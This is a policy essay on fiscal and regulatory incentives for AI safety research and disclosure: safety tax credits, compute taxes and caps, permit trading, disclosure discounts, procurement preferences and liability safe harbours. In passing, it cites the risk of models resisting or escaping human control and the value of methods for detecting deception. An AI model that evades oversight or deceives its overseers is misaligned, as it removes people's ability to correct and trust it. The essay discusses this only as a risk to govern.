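### What became of the two proposals

Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation would lobby Republicans to include its tax credit in the large budget bill they were preparing in 2025, and that Republicans had almost no interest in new AI regulation. A tax measure has an advantage in Congress because it can go in a budget bill. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that budget bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, while most others need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

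That advantage mattered for the bill, which passed the Senate 51–50 on the vice president's tie-breaking vote before President Trump signed it on 4 July 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. But Congress did not include the safety credit in the bill.

Since then, no member of Congress appears to have introduced the credit as a separate bill. The AI tax credits now under discussion are mostly about workers. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists one bill that would pay employers 30% of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year, and another that would create a 50% credit for cybersecurity training.

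Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan remains an academic proposal, and it became milder before publication. The abstract of the 2025 draft, in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, listed escalating tax penalties for companies that broke safety rules. The abstract of the published article omits the penalties but keeps recapture. This change makes the plan more acceptable to lawmakers who oppose mandates, but it removes the part that would have applied to developers who claim no tax benefits.

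### Whether research credits increase research

Economists have studied general research credits for decades, and most find that companies respond by spending more on research. Hall (1993), in *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s*, compared US manufacturing companies' research spending with changes in its after-tax cost, using their published accounts. She estimated that the federal credit produced about $2 billion a year in extra research for about $1 billion in lost tax revenue, and that companies took several years to adjust fully.

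*Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?* (Rao, 2016) uses confidential IRS data from 1981 to 1991. It finds that a 10% fall in the cost of research led the average company to raise its research spending, as a share of sales, by 19.8% in the short run. Companies responded largely by spending more on the kinds of research that qualified for the credit. This is encouraging for a safety credit because it suggests that the definition of qualifying research can influence which research companies do. However, a bad definition could direct spending to the wrong research, or only change what companies write on their tax returns.

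Research spending can rise faster than the amount of research done. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that government research money partly raised scientists' pay, and that estimates of the money's effect could be 30% to 50% too high if they ignored this. Experienced AI safety researchers are scarce, so a tax credit could lead companies to outbid each other for the same people. The credit would probably do more for projects that need compute than for those that need senior staff.

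The closest precedent for a credit aimed at neglected research is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. It gave companies a credit for half the cost of clinical trials for drugs against rare diseases, generally those that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. Congress reduced the rate to 25% in 2017. The FDA has approved hundreds of these drugs since 1983. Arbel argues that drug companies, like AI developers, already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed where they spent additional money.

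The approvals alone can't show what the credit achieved, because the same law gave each drug seven years of protection from competition. *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Yin, 2008) tracked new clinical trials for many rare diseases before and after the law. For the more common of these diseases, trials increased significantly and stayed higher, but the effect was much more limited for the rarest. The incentives worked best where a company could also expect reasonable sales.

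If the same pattern held for AI, a credit would mostly increase research that helps sell a product, such as work on making models more reliable. It would do less to increase research on the risk of models resisting human control, because no customer is asking for that research.

Companies also adapted to the legal definition of a rare disease. In *R&D Policy, Agency Costs and Innovation in Personalized Medicine* (2009), Yin found that part of the response was drugs for narrow subdivisions of common diseases. Eyal-Cohen herself is working on an article called *Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall*, according to her 2026 CV, and the title suggests that she has reservations about the credit.

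### How much of the extra research is relabelled

The strongest evidence on relabelling comes from China, where a company could cut its corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% if it met several conditions, including spending a set share of its sales on research (3% for large companies). Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found in tax records that many companies reported just enough research to qualify. Their other administrative expenses dropped at the same threshold, which suggested that some had relabelled ordinary costs as research. The economists estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research.

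Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, reached a similar figure by checking a random sample of claims. In estimates published in 2023, it put error and fraud at 24.4% of the cost of research tax relief for small and medium-sized companies in 2020–21, and at 3.6% for the separate scheme used mainly by large companies. These figures also include honest mistakes and claims for research that never happened.

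The British contrast gives some reason for optimism, because a safety credit would have only a few large claimants and the IRS could examine every one. But safety work is harder to separate from capability work than research is from office costs. Training on human ratings, for example, helps a model refuse dangerous requests and also makes it a better assistant. A company could claim the full cost of that work in good faith.

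Some safety research may even do harm. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) cites earlier work on how supporting alignment research could increase large-scale risks, and advises funders to be more reluctant to support such research. If any project in eight broad areas qualifies for the credit, nobody can refuse it to projects that might increase those risks.

Arbel accepts that the overlap between safety and capability research is the most serious objection to a safety credit, and notes that many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. He replies that developers already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so a company would gain little by diverting a modest safety subsidy to it and could damage its reputation. He and Eyal-Cohen also propose audits.

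The reply answers the concern that developers would divert the credit to capability research. If Developer A secretly spent a $25 million credit this way, it would add only 0.5% to the $5 billion it already spends on that research, which isn't worth risking a scandal.

It does not work for relabelling, which requires no change in what the company does. Suppose Developer A describes $500 million of its capability research as safety research each year. With a fixed baseline and a 25% credit, it collects an extra $125 million a year, and its only cost is the paperwork. Heavy capability spending makes this easier, because there is more research to relabel. Reputational risk is also a weak deterrent, since US tax returns are confidential and people can honestly disagree about how to classify much of the research that overlaps both categories.

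A moving baseline would limit the gain from relabelling, since the relabelled $500 million would earn $125 million only in the first year. But as shown above, it would also remove most of the reward for real safety research. Publication is a better safeguard, as it is for the transparent safety compute minimum. If Developer A relabelled a $50 million project on efficient training, it would earn $12.5 million in credits but could lose $65 million in profit to rivals by publishing the method. Relabelling would still be profitable if rivals already knew the method.

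The definition therefore has to exclude research that companies already have a commercial reason to do and would happily publish. Congress could start by dropping two of the eight areas, data privacy and how people and AI work together, and requiring companies to publish their code as well as their findings. Narotzki, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would begin with broad categories that officials can verify and refine them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. Starting with a few narrow categories seems safer, though, because it is easier to add a tax break than to remove one.

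Auditors could also use a method from the Chinese study. If Developer A's spending on safety research rises by $500 million in the same year that its spending on other research falls by the same amount, they should ask for evidence of what changed.

### Using a checkpoint to release the credit

Haykel would require a developer's safety policy to say what the developer will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, but the credit would not depend on whether the developer followed that plan. A stronger version could make the credit depend on a checkpoint by combining three separate proposals: the credit from Americans for Responsible Innovation, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's recapture, and a mandatory review of each new model. None of these authors proposes the combination.

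The orphan drug tax credit offers a model for dividing the work between agencies. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug is for a rare disease, and the IRS handles the tax claim. For AI, CAISI could approve a developer's safety projects in advance. At the company's next checkpoint, CAISI's examiners would compare the published research with the company's internal records, then send the Treasury a certificate. The examiners would already have access to those records for the review and would know far more about AI than a tax inspector.

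The certificate should depend on openness, not on the model's score, so that Developer A has no extra reason to test less rigorously. If its new model reached the dangerous level, the company would have to stop using it for research but would still receive its $25 million credit. The company would lose the credit if it refused the test, hid results or failed to publish.

If the examiners miss their deadline, a dangerous model should still be held back, but the Treasury can pay the credit on time and recover it later if the claim turns out to be false.

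Withholding one year's credit would cost Developer A too little to make it accept a stop, but making it repay past credits, known as recapture, could cost it more. If the credit covered all its safety research and the government could reclaim three years of payments, Developer A would risk $300 million, or about six weeks of sales from a new model that brings in $200 million a month. The IRS normally has three years to reassess a tax return, so reclaiming more than three years of credits would require a longer limit in the law.

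Congress would probably have to pass the credit and the checkpoint separately. The credit could go into a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority, but a mandatory checkpoint probably could not, because Senate rules let any senator object to a provision whose effect on the budget is only incidental. If the credit passed first, the Treasury could pay it on proof of publication alone, then also require the certificate once the checkpoint became law.

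## Taxes on compute and tax breaks that depend on disclosure

A government can also reward disclosure by taxing compute and charging a lower rate to developers that disclose. Unlike an ordinary tax credit, the lower rate would benefit even developers that make no profit, because they would still owe the compute tax. No published proposal appears to offer such a discount. Several would tax or ration AI, but most are meant to raise revenue or reduce energy use rather than make models safer.

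### A tax below a cap

Calero designed the tax in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* to slow research. It would apply to the compute a company uses for research and development each year, because most improvements in algorithms come from that work. He puts the total at about ten times the compute used in final training runs, though that ratio rests mainly on an estimate for one company in one year.

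Each company would face a hard cap on research compute. Below the cap, a progressive tax would charge a higher rate on each additional block of compute, with a threshold high enough to exempt small companies. A separate limit on individual training runs would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one huge model.

Suppose the government caps Developer A's capability research at $6 billion of compute a year. It doesn't tax the first $2 billion, but it taxes the next $2 billion at 10% and the last $2 billion at 30%. Developer A uses $5 billion, so it owes $200 million plus $300 million, or $500 million. Another $1 billion of research would add $300 million in tax, and anything beyond that would be illegal. These rates are invented. Calero would count FLOP instead of dollars because spending figures are easier to manipulate.

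He combines a tax with a cap because different harms grow in different ways. A tax works well where harm rises smoothly with compute, as he expects for broad social disruption. It discourages the least valuable research first, and a slightly wrong rate discourages only slightly too much or too little. Where harm could jump suddenly, as with a model that escapes human control, a cap prevents a company from simply paying the tax and continuing past the dangerous point.

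A regulator that caps compute knows how much companies can use but not what the limit will cost them. If it taxes compute instead, it knows the cost of each unit but has to guess how far companies will cut back. A tax also restrains companies less as better algorithms make each unit of compute more valuable. Calero sees some benefit in this because it releases part of the overhang that would build up under a fixed cap.

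His plan includes one reward. A company could get a higher cap if the regulator approved its safety case for faster progress. If an extra $1 billion of research would earn Developer A $1.5 billion, permission to do it would be worth $200 million after the 30% tax, at no cost to the Treasury. But the reward would be more of the activity the cap is meant to limit, so a mistaken approval would be more dangerous than a wasted tax credit. The regulator could at least require the company to publish the safety case.

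A company could evade the plan by describing research as work for customers. Examiners could roughly check for this by subtracting customers' use from all the compute the company owns, but a dishonest company would inflate the figure for customers. A single large training run is harder to disguise, which is another reason for the separate limit. Calero also warns that companies might split up to get several caps, and that caps on each company would hold back only the leaders while others caught up.

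### Taxes on using AI

To slow job losses, Calero would add a tax on deployment whose rate rises with the model's capability. He assumes that the most capable systems are more likely to replace workers, while weaker ones mostly help them. If job losses turned out to follow total AI use instead, he would switch to a flat rate. Either rate could go only so high before customers stopped paying for commercial models and moved to open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

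The simplest tax on use is a token tax, a surcharge on the text a model processes or writes for a customer. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose one to replace revenue that governments could lose if AI takes over paid work. At a 10% rate, a developer would owe ten cents on each dollar it billed. The tax would apply only to final consumers, not to businesses that use AI to make something else. The customer's country would collect it, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

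They prefer tokens to FLOP because developers keep making models more efficient. If a developer halves the operations needed to generate 1,000 tokens, a tax on FLOP also halves, even though the text may replace just as much human work.

For a safety regulator, FLOP is a better tax base than tokens. A tax on FLOP can cover a model that works only on its developer's own research, which a token tax would miss because the model produces no sales. Token counts are also hard to check. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers compare a developer's figures with their own logs, with a standard charge for each type of model as a fallback and an audit of the model as a last resort. They concede that the first two methods are not yet reliable.

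The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a House bill introduced in August, would create a token tax. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more, and that the rates would rise with unemployment. Developer A would owe at least $600 million if all of its $20 billion in revenue came from AI. The money would fund public jobs in fields such as housing and child care.

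### Trading permits for compute

In a cap-and-trade system, the government issues a limited number of permits, and companies can sell the ones they don't need. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose permits for running models but not for training them, because they fear that limits on training would damage research. They want to reduce energy use and help universities and small companies compete.

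The government would give each company free permits, so that it has less reason to move abroad, according to this formula:

*permits* = *output* × *benchmark* × *adjustment*

Output is the number of operations the company runs, and the benchmark is the energy an efficient company would need for each one. The government can use the adjustment to favour clean electricity, for example. If the adjustment is 1, a company that uses 20% more energy per operation than the benchmark gets permits for 83% of its work and must buy the rest. A company that uses 20% less gets permits for 125% of its work and can sell the surplus.

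Because permits increase with output, the total number of permits can grow with the industry. The system therefore rewards efficiency but does not set a firm cap on compute, and a firm cap is the main thing a safety regulator would want from it.

Bornstein and Bedi do derive a reduction in compute from a simple model, in which a company weighs better performance against cost and chooses to run

*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1))

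operations. Here *a* is the cost of an operation, *b* is the price of a permit for it, and *k* measures how quickly extra compute improves performance. If *k* is 1 and a permit costs as much as the operation itself, the company runs about 29% fewer operations than it would without permits. The number of permits appears nowhere in the formula. In this model the price does all the work, just as a tax would.

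A permit-trading scheme designed for safety would have to cover research and fix the total number of permits. Calero is sceptical even of that, because a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it is emitted, whereas a computing operation is riskier at a frontier developer than at a start-up. Trading would move permits to whoever could pay most, possibly the company closest to building a dangerous model.

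### What the proposals are for

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ways policymakers could raise revenue, make data centres bear the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check corporate power. The bills in Congress have similar aims. One would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity (Leddy, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff, sets out Oregon Senator Ron Wyden's plan to tax data centres' revenue.

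| Proposal | What it taxes or limits | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Calero's research tax and caps | Research compute and large training runs | Safety, and time for society to adapt |
| Calero's deployment tax | Use of the more capable models | Slower job losses |
| Irwin and colleagues' token tax | Tokens sold to final consumers | Revenue |
| *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* | Tokens or AI revenue | Money for public jobs |
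| Bornstein and Bedi's permits | Energy used to run models | Lower energy use and fairer competition |
| Electricity tax | Power used by data centres | Money for communities and public lands |
| Wyden's tax | Data centres' revenue | Money for affected workers and communities |

### A lower charge for developers that disclose

Suppose the law puts a 5% charge on all of a developer's compute spending. A developer that spends $10 billion on compute owes $500 million. If disclosure reduces the charge by 40%, the developer saves $200 million and pays $300 million. Both percentages are illustrative.

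A charge on all compute is easier to administer than Calero's tax because examiners don't have to separate research from work for customers. But it does much less to slow research. The flat charge and the progressive tax in the earlier example both cost Developer A $500 million, but another $1 billion of research would add $50 million to the flat charge and $300 million to the progressive tax.

The $200 million discount is twice as large as the most generous version of the safety research credit. If Developer A is profitable and can deduct the charge from its taxable income, the discount is worth about $158 million, because a smaller charge also means a smaller deduction.

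The government should divide the discount among separate disclosures. Suppose it wants four things from Developer A, and that giving them up would cost the company the following amounts after counting any goodwill:

| Disclosure | Net cost to Developer A |
|---|---|
| Breakdown of compute use | $5 million |
| Accounts of near misses | $20 million |
| Method for monitoring AI systems, with code | $35 million |
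| Code for its private capability tests | $190 million |

Disclosing all four items would cost Developer A $250 million, so it would disclose none of them for an all-or-nothing discount of $200 million. If each item earned a quarter of the discount, or $50 million, Developer A would disclose the first three, and the government would give up only $150 million in revenue.

A discount also makes compute cheaper for the companies that earn it. If the government thinks 5% is the right tax for the risk, it should set the full rate at about 8.3%, so that a developer with the 40% discount still pays 5%. Developer A would then owe $500 million if it disclosed everything and $833 million if it disclosed nothing.

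The timing of the discount also matters. Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that a developer would get back, with interest, if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. Like other rewards for good results, this would encourage the developer to hide problems, so the refund should depend on disclosure instead. Developer A could pay the full $500 million at the start of the year and get $200 million back once examiners had checked what it published. That way, it could not take the discount and then fail to publish.

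### Putting conditions on data centre tax breaks

Congress could put conditions on existing tax breaks instead of creating a new charge. The most important federal tax break for data centres is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in its first year of use. At the state level, Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres was worth nearly $2 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026).

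Bonus depreciation is worth less than the tax it saves in the first year. If Developer A buys $2 billion of chips and deducts the whole cost at once, it saves $420 million in tax that year. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save the same total, but in five instalments worth about $350 million today at a 10% discount rate. Deducting everything immediately is therefore worth about $70 million more. The normal schedule allows larger deductions in the early years, which would slightly reduce this benefit.

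The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S.5054), from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, would require every operator of a data centre that draws at least 25 megawatts to report its water and electricity use, emissions, backup power and local rules on how far buildings must stand from property boundaries. Operators would not have to report anything about models, training runs or safety tests, so the bill does not tie the tax break to openness about research practices.

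Reporting the energy data would be compulsory and would not earn a tax break. Penalties would be up to $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 a day for knowingly failing to report or filing false information. A separate part of the bill would deny AI data centres bonus depreciation unless they had a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a rating system for environmentally friendly buildings. A centre would count as an AI data centre if it had at least one graphics chip and at least 20% of its use was for AI, though the bill gives no method for calculating that share.

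Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *S. 5054 (119th)*, lists it as in the Senate Finance Committee. Soon afterwards, the law firm King & Spalding judged in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the session. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

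The LEED exception is still a useful template. Congress could withdraw bonus depreciation by default and restore it for companies that earn the same checkpoint certificate that the research credit would require. A second bill in Warner's package, S.5061, includes a possible checkpoint. It would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release. The two bills are not linked, and S.5061 would not require the agency's approval.

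The company receiving the tax break may not be the one doing the research. If Developer A rents its data centres, their owners get the depreciation but know little about how Developer A tests its models. To address a similar problem with their tax, Wyden's staff suggested special rules for any data centre that sells more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. The same test could link an owner's tax break to disclosure by its main customer. Developer A would easily meet the spending threshold, and owners could charge it higher rent if its secrecy cost them money.

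Congress may remove the tax breaks before anyone can make them depend on disclosure. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, and Wyden will become chairman of the Finance Committee, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). His October draft would also deny data centres the general research credit. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) identifies removing tax incentives as the part most likely to pass, partly because some Republicans have proposed similar cuts.

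Whether a conditional tax break is a reward or a punishment depends on what people think companies should normally pay. An article from the libertarian think tank Cato, *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy*, treats bonus depreciation as neutral taxation, since it lets companies deduct costs when they pay them. On that view, withholding it from secretive developers would be a penalty. Developers would face the same choice either way, but they would probably fight harder to keep a benefit they already have than to win a new one.

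### The case against taxing compute

A tax in one country gives developers a reason to build in another. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, notes that AI companies are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, 2026) makes the same objection to Warner's and Wyden's plans, neither of which covers data centres abroad.

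Irwin and colleagues would avoid much of this problem by taxing AI where the customer is, so moving the servers would not reduce the tax. Research has no customer, but a charge could cover all the compute that a US developer uses worldwide. Developer A would then have to move the company itself to escape the charge. Calero accepts that foreign competition limits what one country can do. He thinks his plan might become possible through an international agreement, or if the US gained a large enough lead to act alone.

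Taxes could also slow the adoption of useful AI. ITIF argues that higher prices would discourage small businesses in particular, at a time when forecasters expect US productivity to grow by only 1.4% a year. This is a strong argument against a high tax on all use, but a weaker one against the illustrative charge here. If Developer A disclosed enough to pay only $300 million and passed all of it on to customers, its prices would rise by about 1.5%.

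The same small charge could hurt a company with thin profits. Michel's *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* (2026) models a data centre with $220 million in revenue and $33 million in profit, a 15% margin. A 3% tax on revenue would cost it $6.6 million, a fifth of its profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where existing taxes take 80% of profit, the new tax would take the rest. A compute charge would have the same effect, because a company owes it whether or not it makes a profit.

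If the purpose is only to raise money, this is a good reason to tax profits instead. A charge for risk is different, because an unprofitable company's model can be as dangerous as a profitable one's. But it would favour rich developers over poorer ones, and if the poorer ones were more careful, the industry could become less safe.

Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax on AI probably can't both slow AI down much and raise a lot of money, because a sharp drop in AI use leaves little to tax. They would rather tax capital income more effectively, since much of the profit from AI is likely to take that form.

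A tax can reduce spending on compute and still raise more revenue, though the two goals conflict. If raising the rate from 5% to 20% made Developer A halve its compute spending to $5 billion, its tax bill would still double to $1 billion. That is less than the $2 billion the government might have expected had spending stayed the same.

A disclosure discount adds another conflict. Disclosure would cut Developer A's tax from $500 million to $300 million, so officials who rely on the full amount have a reason to make the discount hard to earn. It would be better to spend the revenue on things that can be cut when it falls, such as grants for outside safety research, than on permanent programmes.

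## Rewards outside the tax code

Governments can also reward openness with public contracts, access to restricted data, protection from lawsuits, fewer inspections or official praise. Most of these cost the Treasury little, but they can leave the public worse off, for example when an injured person can no longer sue or a regulator asks fewer questions.

| Reward | What the developer must show | What it gets | What the public gives up | How the benefit ends |
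|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference in public contracts | The disclosures listed in the tender | A better chance of winning | Sometimes a higher price or a weaker product | The agency drops the preference at the next tender |
| Government data or computing power | A safety project and a promise to publish | Material it may not be able to buy | Some security, and capacity that others could have used | The agency closes the account |
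| Safe harbour | A certificate or an audit | A smaller risk of paying damages | Compensation for some victims, and part of the deterrent | The certificate lapses, or a court rejects the defence |
| Lighter supervision | That it follows an approved code | Simpler paperwork and fewer questions | Some chances to catch a problem early | The regulator returns to ordinary checks |
| Public recognition | Published safety work | Reputation and recruits | Little money, but some of the government's credibility | The government withdraws the award, though the publicity remains |

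### Public contracts

Arbel would create an "AI Safety Charter" for companies that demonstrate leadership in safety. They would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government datasets for safety research. He does not define leadership in safety or say how much priority these companies should get, leaving both to whoever writes the rules.

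Suppose a federal agency gives transparent developers a 10% price preference. A secretive rival bids $200 million for a contract and Developer A bids $215 million. The agency treats the rival's bid as $220 million, so Developer A wins and taxpayers pay an extra $15 million. If 20% of the contract price is profit, Developer A earns $43 million. That is enough to justify publishing the monitoring method from the previous section, at a net cost of $35 million, but not the code for its capability tests, at a net cost of $190 million. A preference across all federal contracts could achieve more, because a single disclosure could help the company win many contracts.

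The procurement preference has no effect on a developer that sells little to government, and it changes who wins only when bids are close. It also gives officials a way to favour companies they like. Arbel cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to a leading developer. A government with that much influence should have to list the required disclosures in the tender, so that a losing bidder can check whether the winner made them.

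Arbel's precedent is Operation Warp Speed, which used federal money and purchasing power to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. In that case, the government was buying what it wanted companies to develop. But an agency buying a coding assistant mainly wants one that codes well, and may accept thin evidence of safety to get it. A prize of, say, $50 million for the first published method that reliably detects deception in a frontier model would be closer to the vaccine programme. The government would pay only after examiners confirmed that the method worked.

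Withdrawing a preference at the next tender is much easier than cancelling a contract once an agency's staff depend on the model every day.

### Data, computing power and patents

Free computing power would not persuade a frontier developer to disclose much. Developer A spends about $27 million a day on compute, so a public grant worth $10 million would cover less than nine hours of its computing. The same grant would be more useful to university researchers testing the methods Developer A published.

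Government data could be a more attractive reward, because companies can't buy some of it, such as classified records of cyberattacks. These records would help a developer test whether its model can carry out similar attacks, but they could also help it train a model that can. Once the developer has a copy, the government can't reliably get it back. Keeping the data on government computers and running the developer's tests there would be safer, because officials could end access by closing an account. Access to rivals' safety reports can also serve as a reward, as in the reciprocal exchange that Kolt and colleagues proposed.

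Arbel also suggests using patents. A developer that invented a safety technique would have to license it to anyone on fair terms at a modest royalty. In the first section's example, publishing the monitoring method would cost Developer A $55 million and gain it only $20 million. If three rivals each paid $15 million in royalties, the gain would rise to $65 million and the company would publish, at no cost to the Treasury.

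The royalties are hard to collect because a rival can read the patent and use the method inside its own data centres, where Developer A cannot detect it. Patent offices also often take years to decide, by which time the method may be out of date. Patents are therefore better suited to techniques that are visible in a product than to those a company uses only in research.

### How California's safe harbour shrank

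A safe harbour protects a company from some liability or enforcement if it meets stated conditions. California's SB 813 began as a very strong one. In its March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have approved private certifiers, and their certification would have defeated any claim for injury or property damage that a model caused while certified, unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

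The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gave a hypothetical example of what this could mean. A company puts certified self-driving software into its fleet, notices serious faults, and sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer. Companies using certified models would also have a reason not to investigate faults, since evidence that they knew about a danger might help prove intent.

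The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's approval, but the bill gave no clear way to monitor certifiers beyond their annual reports and self-audits. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, thought only a handful of bodies, including itself, were qualified to become certifiers.

Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to weaken the protection so that a certificate would create only a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. By January 2026, the bill's official summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included even that presumption. TechNet, an industry group that had also opposed the original version, now objected that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

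A later version of SB 813, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), would have set up a state commission to write two voluntary standards, one for systems that met the law and one for systems that did substantially better. The second would have been useful to anyone designing a reward, because purchasing officers could have used it to identify leading developers. Lawmakers removed the commission and both standards before the governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

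The final text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop rules for recognising expert auditors. Developers do not have to hire these auditors, and the state does not endorse any model. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows a standard the agency identifies is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

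This reward is small because, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in opposing the original bill, a company can already argue in court that it met its duty of care by following meaningful standards. The law mainly makes such standards and auditors easier to find. Arbel expects rewards to have a similar effect over time, because a practice that many companies adopt can become the "reasonable care" that courts expect from all of them.

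The public gives up correspondingly little, since victims can still sue. The agency must also create procedures for suspending auditors over false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records or security lapses. Illinois lawmakers passed a bill in 2026 that would require large developers to have yearly independent audits, so a reward for having one would be wasted there.

### Protecting paperwork instead of safety

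A safe harbour can make a company less careful, even if it is weaker than immunity. Suppose Developer A has a 10% chance each year of an accident that causes $1 billion in damage, and victims would have a 40% chance of winning in court. Its expected liability is $40 million a year. A monitoring system that costs $20 million a year would reduce the chance of an accident to 4% and the expected liability to $16 million. The company buys the system because the $24 million reduction in liability is more than the system costs.

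If Developer A has immunity, the system saves it nothing. If a presumption of due care instead cuts the victims' chance of winning to 25%, the system saves it $15 million, which is still less than the system costs. In both cases Developer A goes without the system, although it would prevent $60 million of expected damage each year. The weaker version of SB 813 could have had this effect too.

A certifier could require the monitoring system only if the certifier had thought of it. The Judiciary Committee doubted that any certifier could anticipate every risk of a complex system, and predicted that developers would do only the minimum needed for certification.

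One reply is that the protection can lapse when a statement proves false. Suppose Developer A told its certifier that staff reviewed every serious alert about its models, but internal emails show that they reviewed one in five. Developer A would lose the protection and face the full claim. This deters lying well if the lapse goes back to the date of the false statement. Under the original SB 813, protection depended on whether the model had a certificate at the time of the injury, so cancelling the certificate afterwards would not have helped people already hurt.

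Victims also need a way to discover the falsehood. They can't see a company's emails when they file a claim, and a judge might dismiss the case before they can. The law could require a company that relies on a safe harbour to hand over everything it gave the certifier, and the records behind it, at the start of the case.

A lapse rule still does not apply to a company whose paperwork is accurate but useless. For example, a company can truthfully say "We have a process for reviewing alerts" even if nobody acts on them. A safe harbour should therefore accept only statements that records could disprove, such as "Staff review every serious alert within 24 hours", and should not protect a company that knew about a danger and ignored it.

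Two narrower protections would do more for transparency with less harm to victims. A law could stop plaintiffs from using a voluntary near-miss report as evidence of carelessness, since the company might not have written the report without that protection. Plaintiffs could still prove the same facts in other ways. A law could also protect outsiders who test models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours for third-party evaluators because these evaluators can reveal more than developers choose to publish.

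### What Europe offers companies that sign its code

The EU has the most developed example of lighter supervision. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing the code does not change a company's legal duties under the AI Act.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), signatories can rely on the code to show they comply with the Act, and the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Other developers must report the measures they have taken and explain why those are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, because the AI Office will know less about them.

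UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) describes the benefit as a presumption of compliance, whereas the Commission promises only an easier way to demonstrate compliance. The difference matters to Developer A because the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For Developer A that could be $600 million.

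Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list did not include Meta, which had refused to sign in July 2025, or the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

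xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Like a tax discount divided among several disclosures, a code in separate chapters keeps a company partly involved when it would have rejected the whole package.

The Commission was patient at first and said it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

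The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, soon after gaining the power to impose fines. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security and outside testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

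Talking to the regulator seems to have spared companies some formal questions so far. The effect of signing the code by itself is harder to tell, because the recipients of formal questions are still unnamed and outsiders cannot compare Meta's treatment with that of the signatories.

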